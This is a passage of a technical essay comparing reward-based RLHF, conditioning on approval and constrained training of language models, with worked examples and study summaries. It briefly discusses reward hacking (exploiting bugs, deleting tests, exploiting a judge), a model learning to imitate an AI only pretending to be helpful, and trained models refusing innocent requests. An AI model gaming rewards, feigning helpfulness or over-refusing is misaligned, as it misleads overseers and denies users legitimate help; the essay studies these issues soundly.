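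Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. A system that takes ten steps and draws each one from the top 5% can make a particular sequence of steps up to 20^10 times as common, which is again about ten trillion. A developer could apply the rule to complete sequences, but would then have to sample and score them in full. The post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* raises a related problem with keeping a policy close to its starting point. It argues that small updates make a model unlikely to blow up a burning building to get someone out quickly, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. But people want to keep the distribution of outcomes stable, and a small change in action probabilities can change outcomes a great deal.

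### Learning from the model's own attempts

A model that conditions on good human examples can't go far beyond the best of them. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks proposes gradually adding the model's own attempts to the data. In the video game Breakout, for instance, a developer would first train a model to predict people's moves, given the score they went on to achieve, and then prompt it with a high score. The model would play new games, and the developer would add these and their scores to the training data and continue training the model on the mixture.

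The safety of this scheme depends on how the developer chooses the target. It could be a fixed score that is good enough, or a percentile of the scores so far, such as the 95th. Marks prefers the percentile, which makes the system a quantiliser with a standard that rises as play improves. The developer could also favour higher scores by weighting each in proportion to its exponential, which has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Marks is more nervous about this option because a very high score can make an action common even if it was rare in the data.

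Human examples can include values that the score leaves out. If nobody in the data knocks over a vase, a model that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even if vases don't affect the score. Marks also expects new behaviour to spread slowly enough for people to step in. If one of 10,000 stored games exploits a bug to get an enormous score, and the target is the top 5%, that game is only one of the 500 that the model learns to associate with the target. A model that reproduced those 500 faithfully would use the exploit about 0.2% of the time.

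How slow this is depends on the number of rounds. If each round replaces all 10,000 games and the exploit always reaches the top 5%, a single exploit becomes 20 in the next round, or 4% of the top games, and 400 in the round after that, or 80%. The quantiliser's bound of 20 applies to each round separately, so one accident can become the usual behaviour within a few rounds unless someone notices it. Marks suggests having people give negative feedback on the first bad attempts, and always reserving a fixed share of the data, such as half, for the original human examples. Under the same assumptions, reserving half would reduce the growth from 20 times per round to 10.

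A commenter on the post objected that a capable model might need only one example of an exploit. Once it had seen that the exploit exists and that scores can be far higher than it had estimated, it could change its behaviour at once. Marks replied that the developer sets the target from the stored scores, whatever the model estimates, and that the model learns to act as it did in past games with the target score, rather than to achieve that score by whatever means it can. This fairly describes what the training selects for, but it depends on the model reproducing its data faithfully, and Marks acknowledges that the model might behave in new ways when its inputs are unfamiliar.

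The scheme also requires people who can demonstrate the task safely, even if they do it badly. Marks calls this a downgrade from RLHF, which requires only that people can judge the results. That lower requirement was much of what made reward attractive.

### Conditioning a model that predicts the world

The most ambitious case for conditioning treats a language model as a predictor of what the world would contain under given circumstances. A developer could describe a situation likely to produce good work, such as a group of careful experts spending years on a problem, and have the model predict what they would write. The result could be better than anything in the training data, provided that some conceivable person could have written it, whereas a model that imitates known people is unlikely to exceed their abilities. Supporters hope this would be about as safe as imitation and considerably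 more useful.

Human feedback is useful for conditions that are hard to express in a prompt. A prompt can fix the opening words of a document, but it is harder to write one that gives the rest of the document a certain property. Human approval judgments can identify texts with that property. If the Bayesian result holds in practice, the trained model is still a predictor, and the feedback has only changed what its predictions are conditioned on.

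Feedback may not settle which condition the model has learned. A reward for images that people find beautiful is more ambiguous than a reward of 1 for every camera image with a cat in it. The model might learn to predict a more beautiful world, a world that suits this rater's taste, or the work of a sycophant who wants the rater's approval. Similarly, rewards for helpful answers could lead a model to predict a helpful AI or an AI that is pretending to be helpful. Supporters of this approach would rather avoid predicting what any AI would do, because the predicted AI might be dangerous.

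More feedback of the same kind can't separate a helpful AI from one that only pretends to be helpful if both would give the same answers to every training prompt. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the relative odds of two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and here both AIs would earn the same approval. To distinguish them, the developer needs prompts that they would answer differently and raters who can tell which answer is better.

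It is also uncertain whether ordinary RLHF produces a conditioned predictor. Supporters themselves point out that trained models often settle on one successful kind of answer and stop giving others that are just as good. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse even innocent requests. The exact posterior would keep equally good answers in their original proportions. This narrowing might be useful if it removes strange outputs that no person would write, but it shows that real training departs from the theory in at least one respect, and may do so in others that are harder to see.

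### The best answer or the original spread

Defenders of reward training question whether closeness to the reference model has any value in itself. They argue that in most uses, people want the answer that looks best given what the model knows. A program that needs the shortest path through a maze, for example, does worse if it spreads its choices over several short paths. When variety is part of the goal, a developer can reward it. If a user wants ten slogans, each new one should earn less the more it resembles the earlier ones. These defenders see no particular reason to think that web text has the right amount or kind of variety. They consider the KL penalty a useful shortcut that keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes so that the preference model can keep up. In the long run, they would rather describe the goal more accurately and optimise for it.

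Supporters of conditioning argue that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on whether a model is telling the truth about very complex matters, and that staying close to existing text limits the damage from bad feedback. They add that web text already contains a great deal of human knowledge and reasoning. If the policy stays near that text, the preference model has to be accurate only on familiar kinds of text, which is easier than being accurate on every possible string.

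In the example of the three answers, the model gives the answer that scores 2 in 95% of cases when β is 0.25, 34% when β is 1, and 10% before training. If the raters are right and that answer is excellent, a β of 1 loses much of the benefit. If they were misled and it is a persuasive falsehood, users receive a falsehood at those rates, and the untrained reference model is better than either trained one. Staying close to the reference model is therefore most useful where raters are least reliable and the reference model is fairly trustworthy. It is less useful where web text is itself full of misconceptions, because conditioning preserves whatever the raters fail to mark down.

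The two sides are also partly thinking of different products. For someone who wants a source of knowledge and common sense, preserving what the model learned from human writing may be valuable in itself. An agent that queries a search engine and acts on the replies has to make good decisions, and its results depend on its environment as well as on the text it produces. For such an agent, closeness to the reference model matters only if it leads to better decisions. Lambert reports that limits on how far a policy can move are coming back into favour as tool use becomes widespread. But developers now use them to limit drift from the distribution that produced the training samples, which moves as the policy improves. The limits can therefore keep training stable without holding the model to what it would have written before it received any feedback.

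## The case for using human judgments only as a constraint

Reward training and conditioning both make an answer more common the more raters approve of it. Supporters of using judgments only as a constraint want to avoid this because they think people are better at spotting an unacceptable answer than at choosing between acceptable ones. They conclude that a developer should use human judgments to rule answers out and take the model's objective from elsewhere, such as a test with a known answer, a measurement of results in the world, or what the reference model would write anyway.

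This position differs from how constrained training is usually done. Developers of the constrained systems described below use limits as an engineering method to keep a helpful model from doing harm, and most still train the model to maximise human preference.

### Rejecting and ranking

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that researchers should concentrate on learning what people reject instead of what they prefer. A rater who chooses between two answers about a dripping tap is weighing accuracy, detail, tone and length together, and the right amount of detail depends on what the user already knows. One choice can't record all of this. Cheng thinks it often records only a superficial feature that correlates with quality, such as agreement with the user. Errors are easier to isolate. An answer that names the wrong washer is wrong for every user, and a rater can check that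 without deciding how much tone matters.

Cheng also argues that prohibitions accumulate in a way that preferences do not. Each new prohibition removes some answers and never restores any that earlier ones removed. Preference labels can contradict each other, because one user may prefer answer A to answer B while another prefers B. Cheng expects that after enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer will be acceptable.

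That last step doesn't follow. "I can't help with plumbing" contains no error and no danger, so prohibiting errors and dangers doesn't rule it out. A developer could also prohibit unhelpful answers, but raters would then have to decide how helpful an answer must be, which is close to the judgment they were meant to avoid. Prohibitions can also conflict. If one forbids refusing a question about medicine doses, and another forbids any answer that could help someone take an overdose, there may be no permitted response. Cheng accepts that constraints may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would keep preference learning for them while using constraints for safety, factual accuracy and consistency.

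Cheng's position paper contains no experiments. The best evidence for its argument comes from negative sample reinforcement, which penalises a model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems without rewarding the right ones. This method matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks because the probability taken from wrong solutions moved to others that were already likely under the model. This suggests that rejection can be enough when the reference model is already capable. But mathematics problems have known answers, so the result doesn't show that people can identify errors as reliably as a check against those answers.

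*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence about people. Raters agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time when ranking answers by helpfulness and 61% when ranking them by harmlessness. Guessing would have given about 50% on all three. Since ranking by harmlessness was as hard as ranking by helpfulness, the higher agreement on safety came from asking a yes-or-no question. However, the prompts were written to provoke harmful answers, and answers to everyday requests may contain fewer clear violations.

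### Training against a limit

With r for the reward, c for the cost and τ for the limit on the average cost, the problem in constrained training is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and otherwise falls, though never below zero. For any fixed λ, the best policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with the combined score r − λc in place of the reward:

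$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the reference model is equally likely to suggest a plunger or a mixture of two chemical cleaners that may give off toxic gas. Raters who consider only helpfulness give the plunger a reward of 1 and the mixture a reward of 3. Raters who consider only harm give the plunger a cost of −2 and the mixture a cost of 2. With β at 1, the results are as follows.

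| Multiplier λ | Answers suggesting the mixture | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | −1.5 |

If the limit is zero, λ settles at 0.5 and half the answers still suggest the mixture. The developer has to set the limit at −1.5 to reduce that to 12%. If the reference model had already met the limit and the reward did not push it over, λ would stay at zero and the constraint would have no effect.

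*Safe RLHF* first presents a stricter rule, under which every answer must stay within the limit. The paper describes this rule as hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so it limits the average instead, with an adjustable margin.

Comparisons alone can't settle what a cost of zero means, so their raters also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero. An answer with a cost of 2 then has an 88% chance of being labelled unsafe, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance.

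The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds, writing new prompts to provoke harmful answers before the second and third. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human evaluators rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. By the third round the model was safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness instead of increasing it.

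The team also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable weight in comparisons judged by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the adjustable weight's final value has the same best policy, so the gain probably came from finding a suitable weight and adjusting it during training.

That adjustment can be unstable. A high multiplier makes the policy cautious, the caution lowers the multiplier, and the policy becomes riskier again. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard guarantees apply to the average of the policies produced during training, whereas a developer releases the last one. Their method reduces the oscillation by predicting the next change in both the policy and the multiplier.

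*Safe RLHF* uses human preferences for both the reward and the constraint. Its results are good evidence for asking people about helpfulness and harm separately, but it doesn't test whether a model would do better if human judgments served only as a constraint.

### Limits with a statistical guarantee

A model can meet a limit on average by luck, if its developer happened to measure it on easy prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore add a test before release. They set some prompts aside and train the model on the rest. During training they use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost, so that the finished model is more likely to pass. They then run it on the prompts they set aside and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost:

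$$\bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here c̄ is the measured average, s is the standard deviation, n is the number of test prompts, and t depends on the confidence required. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. The procedure returns the model only if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise, the developer can go back to the old model.

With a limit of zero, a standard deviation of 5 and 4,000 test prompts, the safety margin is 0.10. A model with a measured average of −0.2 passes, but one with a measured average of −0.05 fails even though that is below the limit. With 100 prompts, the margin grows to about 0.65 and both models fail.

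In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers allowed a 10% chance of returning a model that broke the limit, but none of the returned models did. A method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have had about a 4% chance of passing all 30 trials. GPT-4 also compared a larger model trained this way with a model trained by the earlier method, using their answers to 100 new prompts. It judged the new method's answers more helpful in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It judged them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%, and the rest were ties.

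The guarantee covers only the average score from the learned cost model, on prompts like those in the test. It does not cover cases where users learn to rephrase harmful requests or where the cost model misses a kind of harm.

The meaning of the limit is also uncertain. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the additional safe-or-unsafe labels. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so they don't determine which answers fall below zero. High confidence that the average is below zero therefore doesn't imply high confidence that the answers are safe. A limit relative to the reference model, such as an average cost at least 2 points below that model's, avoids this problem because it depends only on differences. But it guarantees only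 an improvement, which may not be enough if the reference model was dangerous.

### Capping the score

A developer can also limit the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use constrained training to prevent overoptimisation, in which the policy raises a score past the point where it is still a useful guide to quality.

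Moskovitz and colleagues combined several scores, each for a different aspect of language quality, and weighted them with Lagrange multipliers instead of choosing the weights by hand. The right cap for each score depended on how strongly the scores were correlated, so a developer couldn't find each cap in isolation. The researchers report that their method improved performance on the final evaluation, and they give a way to search for the caps during a single training run.

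Their experiments are only indirect evidence about human preference, because the scores came from rules. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model. The researchers trained policies to maximise that model's score with no KL penalty, and tracked the score from a separate "gold" model as a proxy for true quality. They repeated this several times and chose the most cautious of the resulting caps. Because there was only one score to cap, the remaining objective was to stay close to the reference model.

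In theory, among policies with a given average score, the one closest to the reference model has the same form as the RLHF solution, so capping one score is a way of choosing β. In the earlier example of fair, good and excellent answers with scores of 0, 1 and 2, holding the average score at 1.06 gives the same policy as setting β to 1. The cap is easier to justify because the developer can set it at the score where measured quality peaks. But finding that peak requires a better measure of quality than the score being capped. If raters can't evaluate the outputs and no other measure is available, the developer can't know where to set the cap.

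### Where constraint and conditioning coincide

When nothing else supplies an objective, the developer can simply ask the model to change as little as possible. Many policies obey any given rule, including one that repeats a single permitted answer forever. We can look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. If A is the set of permitted outputs, then every policy that writes only permitted outputs satisfies

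$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid A)) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)$$

This holds because the reference model's probability for a permitted output is its probability of writing something permitted, multiplied by the probability of that output given that it is permitted. The equation's last term is the same for every such policy, and the first term on the right is zero only when the policy is the reference model conditioned on obeying the rule. The least intrusive constraint for a yes-or-no rule is therefore exact conditioning.

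In the dripping tap example, 40% of the reference model's answers pass. Any policy that satisfies the rule must therefore have a divergence of at least −log 0.4, or 0.92, and the conditioned model reaches this minimum. A policy that always gives the careful answer with praise also satisfies the rule, but its divergence is 4.6.

Korbak and colleagues use this construction for their dialogue system that must never curse. They multiply the reference model's probability for each text by an indicator, b(x), and rescale. They define b(x) as 1 if the text contains a curse and 0 otherwise, which would produce a model that always curses. Their next sentence gives texts with curses a probability of zero, so the definition is clearly reversed.

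The two approaches differ again once there is a reward to maximise. If every output must satisfy a strict rule, the best policy multiplies the conditioned distribution by exp(reward/β), so the reward can still push the policy towards a few extreme answers among those permitted. If the limit applies to the average instead, unacceptable outputs become rarer but none disappears entirely.

### Objectives that are not preferences

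Using human judgments only as a constraint is most attractive when a developer has an objective that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a developer could reward a coding model for passing tests and use human judgments only to forbid unacceptable ways of passing them, such as deleting the tests.

DeepSeek relied mainly on automatic checks to train its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a learned reward model can be exploited during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that keeping it up to date takes extra computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek still used preference-based rewards for general requests that no program could check, but only late in training, because more training on them risked exploitation. DeepSeek therefore agreed with supporters of constraints that maximising preference scores is dangerous, but it responded by using less preference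 reward rather than turning preferences into a limit.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, go further and expect the most capable systems to learn mainly from their own experience. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects this to Sutton's earlier argument that systems with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge eventually beat those that rely on human intuition. If a person scores an action by how good it looks in advance, a model gets no credit for a good idea the person fails to recognise. Silver and Sutton would instead use grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a fitness assistant could learn from changes in a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

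People still choose the goal of such a system, and their satisfaction with the results can change which measurements count towards it, so human judgment shapes the objective as well as limiting it. Measurements can also mislead. A drug that slows the heart, for example, might improve the user's heart-rate readings without making the user fitter. A constraint would be a natural addition here, because a doctor can forbid the drug without ranking every exercise plan.

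*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against using preferences as the target of alignment. It proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and agreed on by the people with a stake in the system. A rater would then judge whether an answer meets those standards, regardless of whether the rater likes it. But such standards can require things as well as forbid them, and a duty to give competent advice, for instance, needs some measure of competence.

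Latham and Moharrami study one way to build a minimum into the training problem once people have agreed on it by other means. Their policy maximises a score learned from one group's preferences while keeping the average score learned from a second, protected group above a floor. They note that this protects the second group only if the labels come from its members and someone can justify the level of the floor.

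### How limits fail

A constraint learned from flawed labels will be flawed too. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found such errors in the cost model from the earlier *Safe RLHF*. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the reply said this wasn't realistic without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model marked this harmless reply as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues think the model reacts too strongly to particular words and can miss harmful answers that avoid them.

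They trace another problem to the use of comparisons. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels. Even if all five answers are safe, the comparisons raise the cost score of the less safe ones, and this can outweigh the labels and cause a safe answer to be scored as unsafe. Their solution is to train on the labels alone, and human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons. *Safe RLHF* had earlier reported that using a plain safety classifier as the cost was much less effective at reducing harm than its mixture of comparisons and labels. The two studies used different data and training methods, so it remains unclear whether yes-or-no judgments are enough to set a good limit.

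A constraint protects against some flaws in the labels, such as the raters' liking for praise in the dripping tap example. But if raters don't notice that an answer is harmful, the constraint won't stop it, and the objective may even favour it.

Suppose that 5% of the reference model's answers are harmful and the limit catches 99% of them. If the policy otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, about one answer in 1,900 will be harmful. But if the objective scores the remaining harmful answers 3 points higher than other answers, and β is 0.3, their odds rise by a factor of about 22,000 and they make up 92% of the policy's answers. The harm caused by a gap in the limit therefore depends heavily on how much the objective favors the answers that get through. Taking the objective from tests or measurements does not remove this danger, because a shortcut that passes the tests can also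 go unnoticed by the raters.

A limit on average cost also allows occasional high-cost answers. If ordinary answers have a cost of −2, a policy can give an answer with a cost of 18 one time in ten and still average zero. Higher statistical confidence doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the developer surer of the average. The costs also may not reflect how bad such an answer would be, because they come from how consistently raters call an answer unsafe or judge it worse than another, not from an estimate of the damage.

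Enforcing the limit on every answer would close this gap, but it is hard to train a model that way. Pandit and colleagues also enforce their limit only on average, because they expect that a limit on every answer would make training brittle by tying it to the single worst violation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions a 2026 method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. Discarding answers that fail a check and sampling again needs no such training, but the check still misses whatever its judge can't recognise.

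The hardest objection to answer is that many tasks have no other objective. No test can score a letter of condolence, and its effect on the reader is hard to measure and comes too late to guide the writing. If a developer uses human judgments only to exclude bad letters, the model will otherwise write as the reference model does. In the example with fair, good and excellent answers, forbidding the fair ones raises the share of excellent ones from 10% to 25%, whereas reward training at β = 1 raises it to 34%. Forbidding the good ones too would raise it to 100%, but raters would then have to tell excellent answers from good ones, and supporters of constraints think people make that kind of judgment badly.

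## What experiments show about conditioning against reward training

In theory, reward training with a KL penalty and conditioning on approval can aim at the same distribution of answers, but no model matches its target exactly, and the two methods penalise different mistakes. Reward training scores answers that the policy π writes, so it minimises KL(π‖π\*), an average over the policy's own answers, where π\* is the target. Conditional training trains the model on texts that earned the rating, so it minimises KL(π\*‖π), an average over the answers the target would give.

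| The policy's mistake | Divergence in reward training | Divergence in conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| It gives one of two equally good kinds of answer 1% of the time instead of 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| It writes nonsense 10% of the time instead of 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

We might therefore expect reward training to make answers less varied and conditional training to produce more bad ones. Both errors shrink as a model gets closer to its target, so only experiments can show whether they matter.

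### Labels during pretraining

In the best-known test of conditional training, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained very small models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The three tasks were to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. Automated scorers were used instead of people on all three. A classifier estimated how likely a text was to be toxic, and two other programs counted pieces of personal information and breaches of the style guide.

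The researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The model learned to predict the markers along with the text. To generate text after training, they started each output with the "good" marker. They compared this method with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the scores. Filtering discards low-scoring documents. Unlikelihood training makes the words in low-scoring passages less probable. Reward-weighted regression gives high-scoring passages more weight, and advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the model's predicted score.

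Conditional training cut the average toxicity score about 13-fold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Across the three tasks, it most consistently balanced removing unwanted text with staying close to the outputs of GPT-3, which the researchers used as a measure of general ability. Filtering removed more style errors from code, but it reduced general ability more on both the code and personal information tasks. With conditional training, a model can learn from the bad text that filtering would remove, without imitating it. However, conditional training was not the best method on a test of whether the code worked.

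The researchers also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke bad outputs, keeping the most effective ones as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but their scores worsened with each round, without levelling off.

Reward-weighted regression allows an indirect comparison with RLHF. It weights each passage by exp(score/β), so with unlimited data the model would match the RLHF formula, with web text in place of the reference model. In these experiments it barely reduced unwanted text and noticeably lowered the model's ability, so a method can do badly even when its target is sound. RLHF may avoid this failure because it learns from the policy's own outputs instead of a fixed collection of text.

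Korbak and colleagues then tested whether feedback could wait until late in pretraining. They trained models normally on half or nine-tenths of the text and used feedback only for the rest. On personal information, where a lower score is better, the model scored 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. It also took ten rounds of hostile prompts to make the score of the model with labels throughout as bad as that of a model given labels only late in training after one round.

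This is good evidence for starting early, but the late-trained models also received less feedback, so it is hard to separate the effects of timing and quantity. It provides little evidence on conditioning against reward, because both sides of the comparison include conditional training. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the late stage, but left it out because their results were not competitive with the other methods. The method may be weaker, or it may just be hard to tune. They also mention that Google's PaLM 2 project later got good results on toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining text.

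### The feedback-conditional policy

More recent work replaces the two markers with written comments. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a correct but repetitive answer and a compact one full of typing errors might both score 0.8, while written comments would preserve the difference. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, trains a model to write an answer that would receive a given comment.

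The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had it write eight answers to each problem. They dropped problems where all eight were right or all eight were wrong, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a comment on each answer. They put the comment before the problem and trained Qwen to predict the answer that had received it. Qwen can therefore also learn from wrong answers, as examples of what gets criticised. After training, they put praise before a new problem to prompt an answer that fits it.

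In a second stage, the model generates its own training data. It answers problems with praise in the prompt, and GPT-5-nano comments on each answer. The model then trains on each answer together with the comment it actually received. If a request for praise produced a bad answer, the model learns to associate that answer with criticism. Each updated model writes the next batch.

The model did learn to use the comments. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. The original model got 63.8%.

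Luo and colleagues compared the method with two that use scores. The first, filtered fine-tuning, trains only on correct answers. The second, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three tests of general reasoning.

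| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method did about as well as the best reward method on both sets of tests. Its lead of 0.3 points in mathematics is too small to mean much. Two of the five benchmarks are competition papers with 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either would raise the average by 0.7 points. GRPO was ahead on two benchmarks and behind on three.

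The comparison also used no human feedback, because GPT-5-nano wrote both the comments and the scores that GRPO maximised. Using the same judge is fair to both methods, but an AI judge marking mathematics is probably more consistent than a crowd of people judging advice or essays. When GPT-5-nano imitated casual users instead of professional reviewers, accuracy fell by 2.5 points, which suggests that conditioning can tolerate rougher comments. But real users might also be wrong or disagree with each other. Luo and colleagues say that their method needs no automatic checks or filtering, but they used correctness to choose the first-stage answers and numerical scores to choose the praise.

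Later in training, GPT-5-nano gave the feedback-conditional model's answers lower scores than GRPO's, although the two models were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids exploiting the judge. This is plausible, because GRPO trained directly on those scores. But the scores covered overall quality, so GRPO's answers may also have been clearer or better explained. Telling exploitation from real improvement would require comparing the answers using a judge that neither method had trained on.

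Conditioning also had its own runaway effect. Some of the praise called answers concise, so the model gave shorter answers. GPT-5-nano praised these for being concise, and training on that praise made later answers even shorter. Answers kept shrinking and training became unstable until the researchers removed comments about length. Repeatedly asking for praise and training on the results pushed the model towards an extreme, even though no score was being maximised.

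### How much of the difference comes from the objective

We can use the same study to compare the effect of replacing reward with conditioning to the effects of other choices. All figures are average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the second stage, with new answers and comments | 28.8% | 38.7% |
| Making four updates per batch of new answers instead of one | 35.3% | 38.7% |
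| Using reviewers' comments instead of casual users' | 32.8% | 35.3% |
| Replacing filtered fine-tuning with conditioning, on fixed answers | 30.4% | 28.8% |
| Replacing GRPO with conditioning, on new answers | 38.4% | 38.7% |

Learning from new answers made by far the largest difference. It also helped reward training, where GRPO added 6.7 points to the model that had already undergone filtered fine-tuning. One change to the training schedule changed the result by 3.4 points, more than ten times the gap between the two objectives, so spending longer tuning one method could easily have reversed their order.

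Even the small remaining gap doesn't show the effect of the objective alone, because the conditional model learned from written comments while GRPO used only numerical scores. If the extra information in the comments helped, conditioning by itself may be slightly worse than reward training. A cleaner test would vary only the objective and give both methods the same scores, starting model, number of new answers and tuning effort.

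The second stage also makes the two methods more alike. When a model trains to predict answers it has just written, the update is the same as in reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every answer. The feedback-conditional policy differs because it pairs each answer with the comment it received. If nearly all the answers earn the praise that the prompt asked for, the comments do little to distinguish them, and training mostly reinforces what the model already does.

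### Feedback as information about an attempt

In a feedback-conditional policy, the comment in the prompt describes the answer the model is about to write, while self-distillation from feedback uses comments on an answer the model has already written. Suppose a program crashes because it divides by zero. A feedback-conditional policy learns that this sort of program gets a complaint about dividing by zero. With self-distillation, the model uses the complaint to learn how to change the program.

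Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use one model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question x, and the environment returns feedback f, such as an error message or a failed test. The teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer. It rereads the student's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word, given what it now knows. The training signal for the word y_t is

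$$\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where y_{<t} stands for the words before it. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that lists the numbers up to n, and the student's code includes n itself. The feedback is that n should be left out. If the student had given the faulty part of the code a probability of 90%, and the teacher gives it 10%, the signal there is −2.2. For parts of the code that the feedback doesn't affect, it is close to zero. GRPO would instead give every word in a failed answer the same negative signal.

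An 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO on recent programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Self-distillation needed a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final result. It still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the signal over each answer, so that all words in an answer got the same value, as they do in GRPO. The written feedback was therefore useful on its own, and judging each word separately added more. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers reached 42.7% and required twice as many generated answers, so most of the benefit depended on correcting the student's own answers.

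The method relies on the model's ability to understand its mistakes. It did worse than GRPO on a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its advantage grew with larger models.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combine feedback with a reward. Their model attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again. It then learns to give the second answer without seeing the critique. The strength and direction of each update depend on how much better or worse the second answer scores than the average first attempt. On a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, this raised first-attempt accuracy to 80%, compared with 37% for GRPO. The gain on MATH500 was smaller, from 53% to 55%. Results were worse when the critique was replaced with a statement that the first answer was correct or incorrect, so the content of the critique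 mattered.

A model with 235 billion parameters wrote these critiques for a learner with 8 billion. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems, so critics no more capable than the learner might help less. Hübotter and colleagues avoid this issue by using error messages and the learner's own successful answers.

These results suggest that feedback is valuable when it specifies what a model should change, but they don't show that self-distillation is better than a feedback-conditional policy. The main comparisons in both studies are with other methods, and their models and tasks differ from those of Luo and colleagues. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) place training methods on a spectrum from those that keep full critiques to those that reduce a judgment to one number. They warn that a model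 trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. They also note that no theory yet establishes when written feedback leads to better policies or faster learning.

### Loss of diversity

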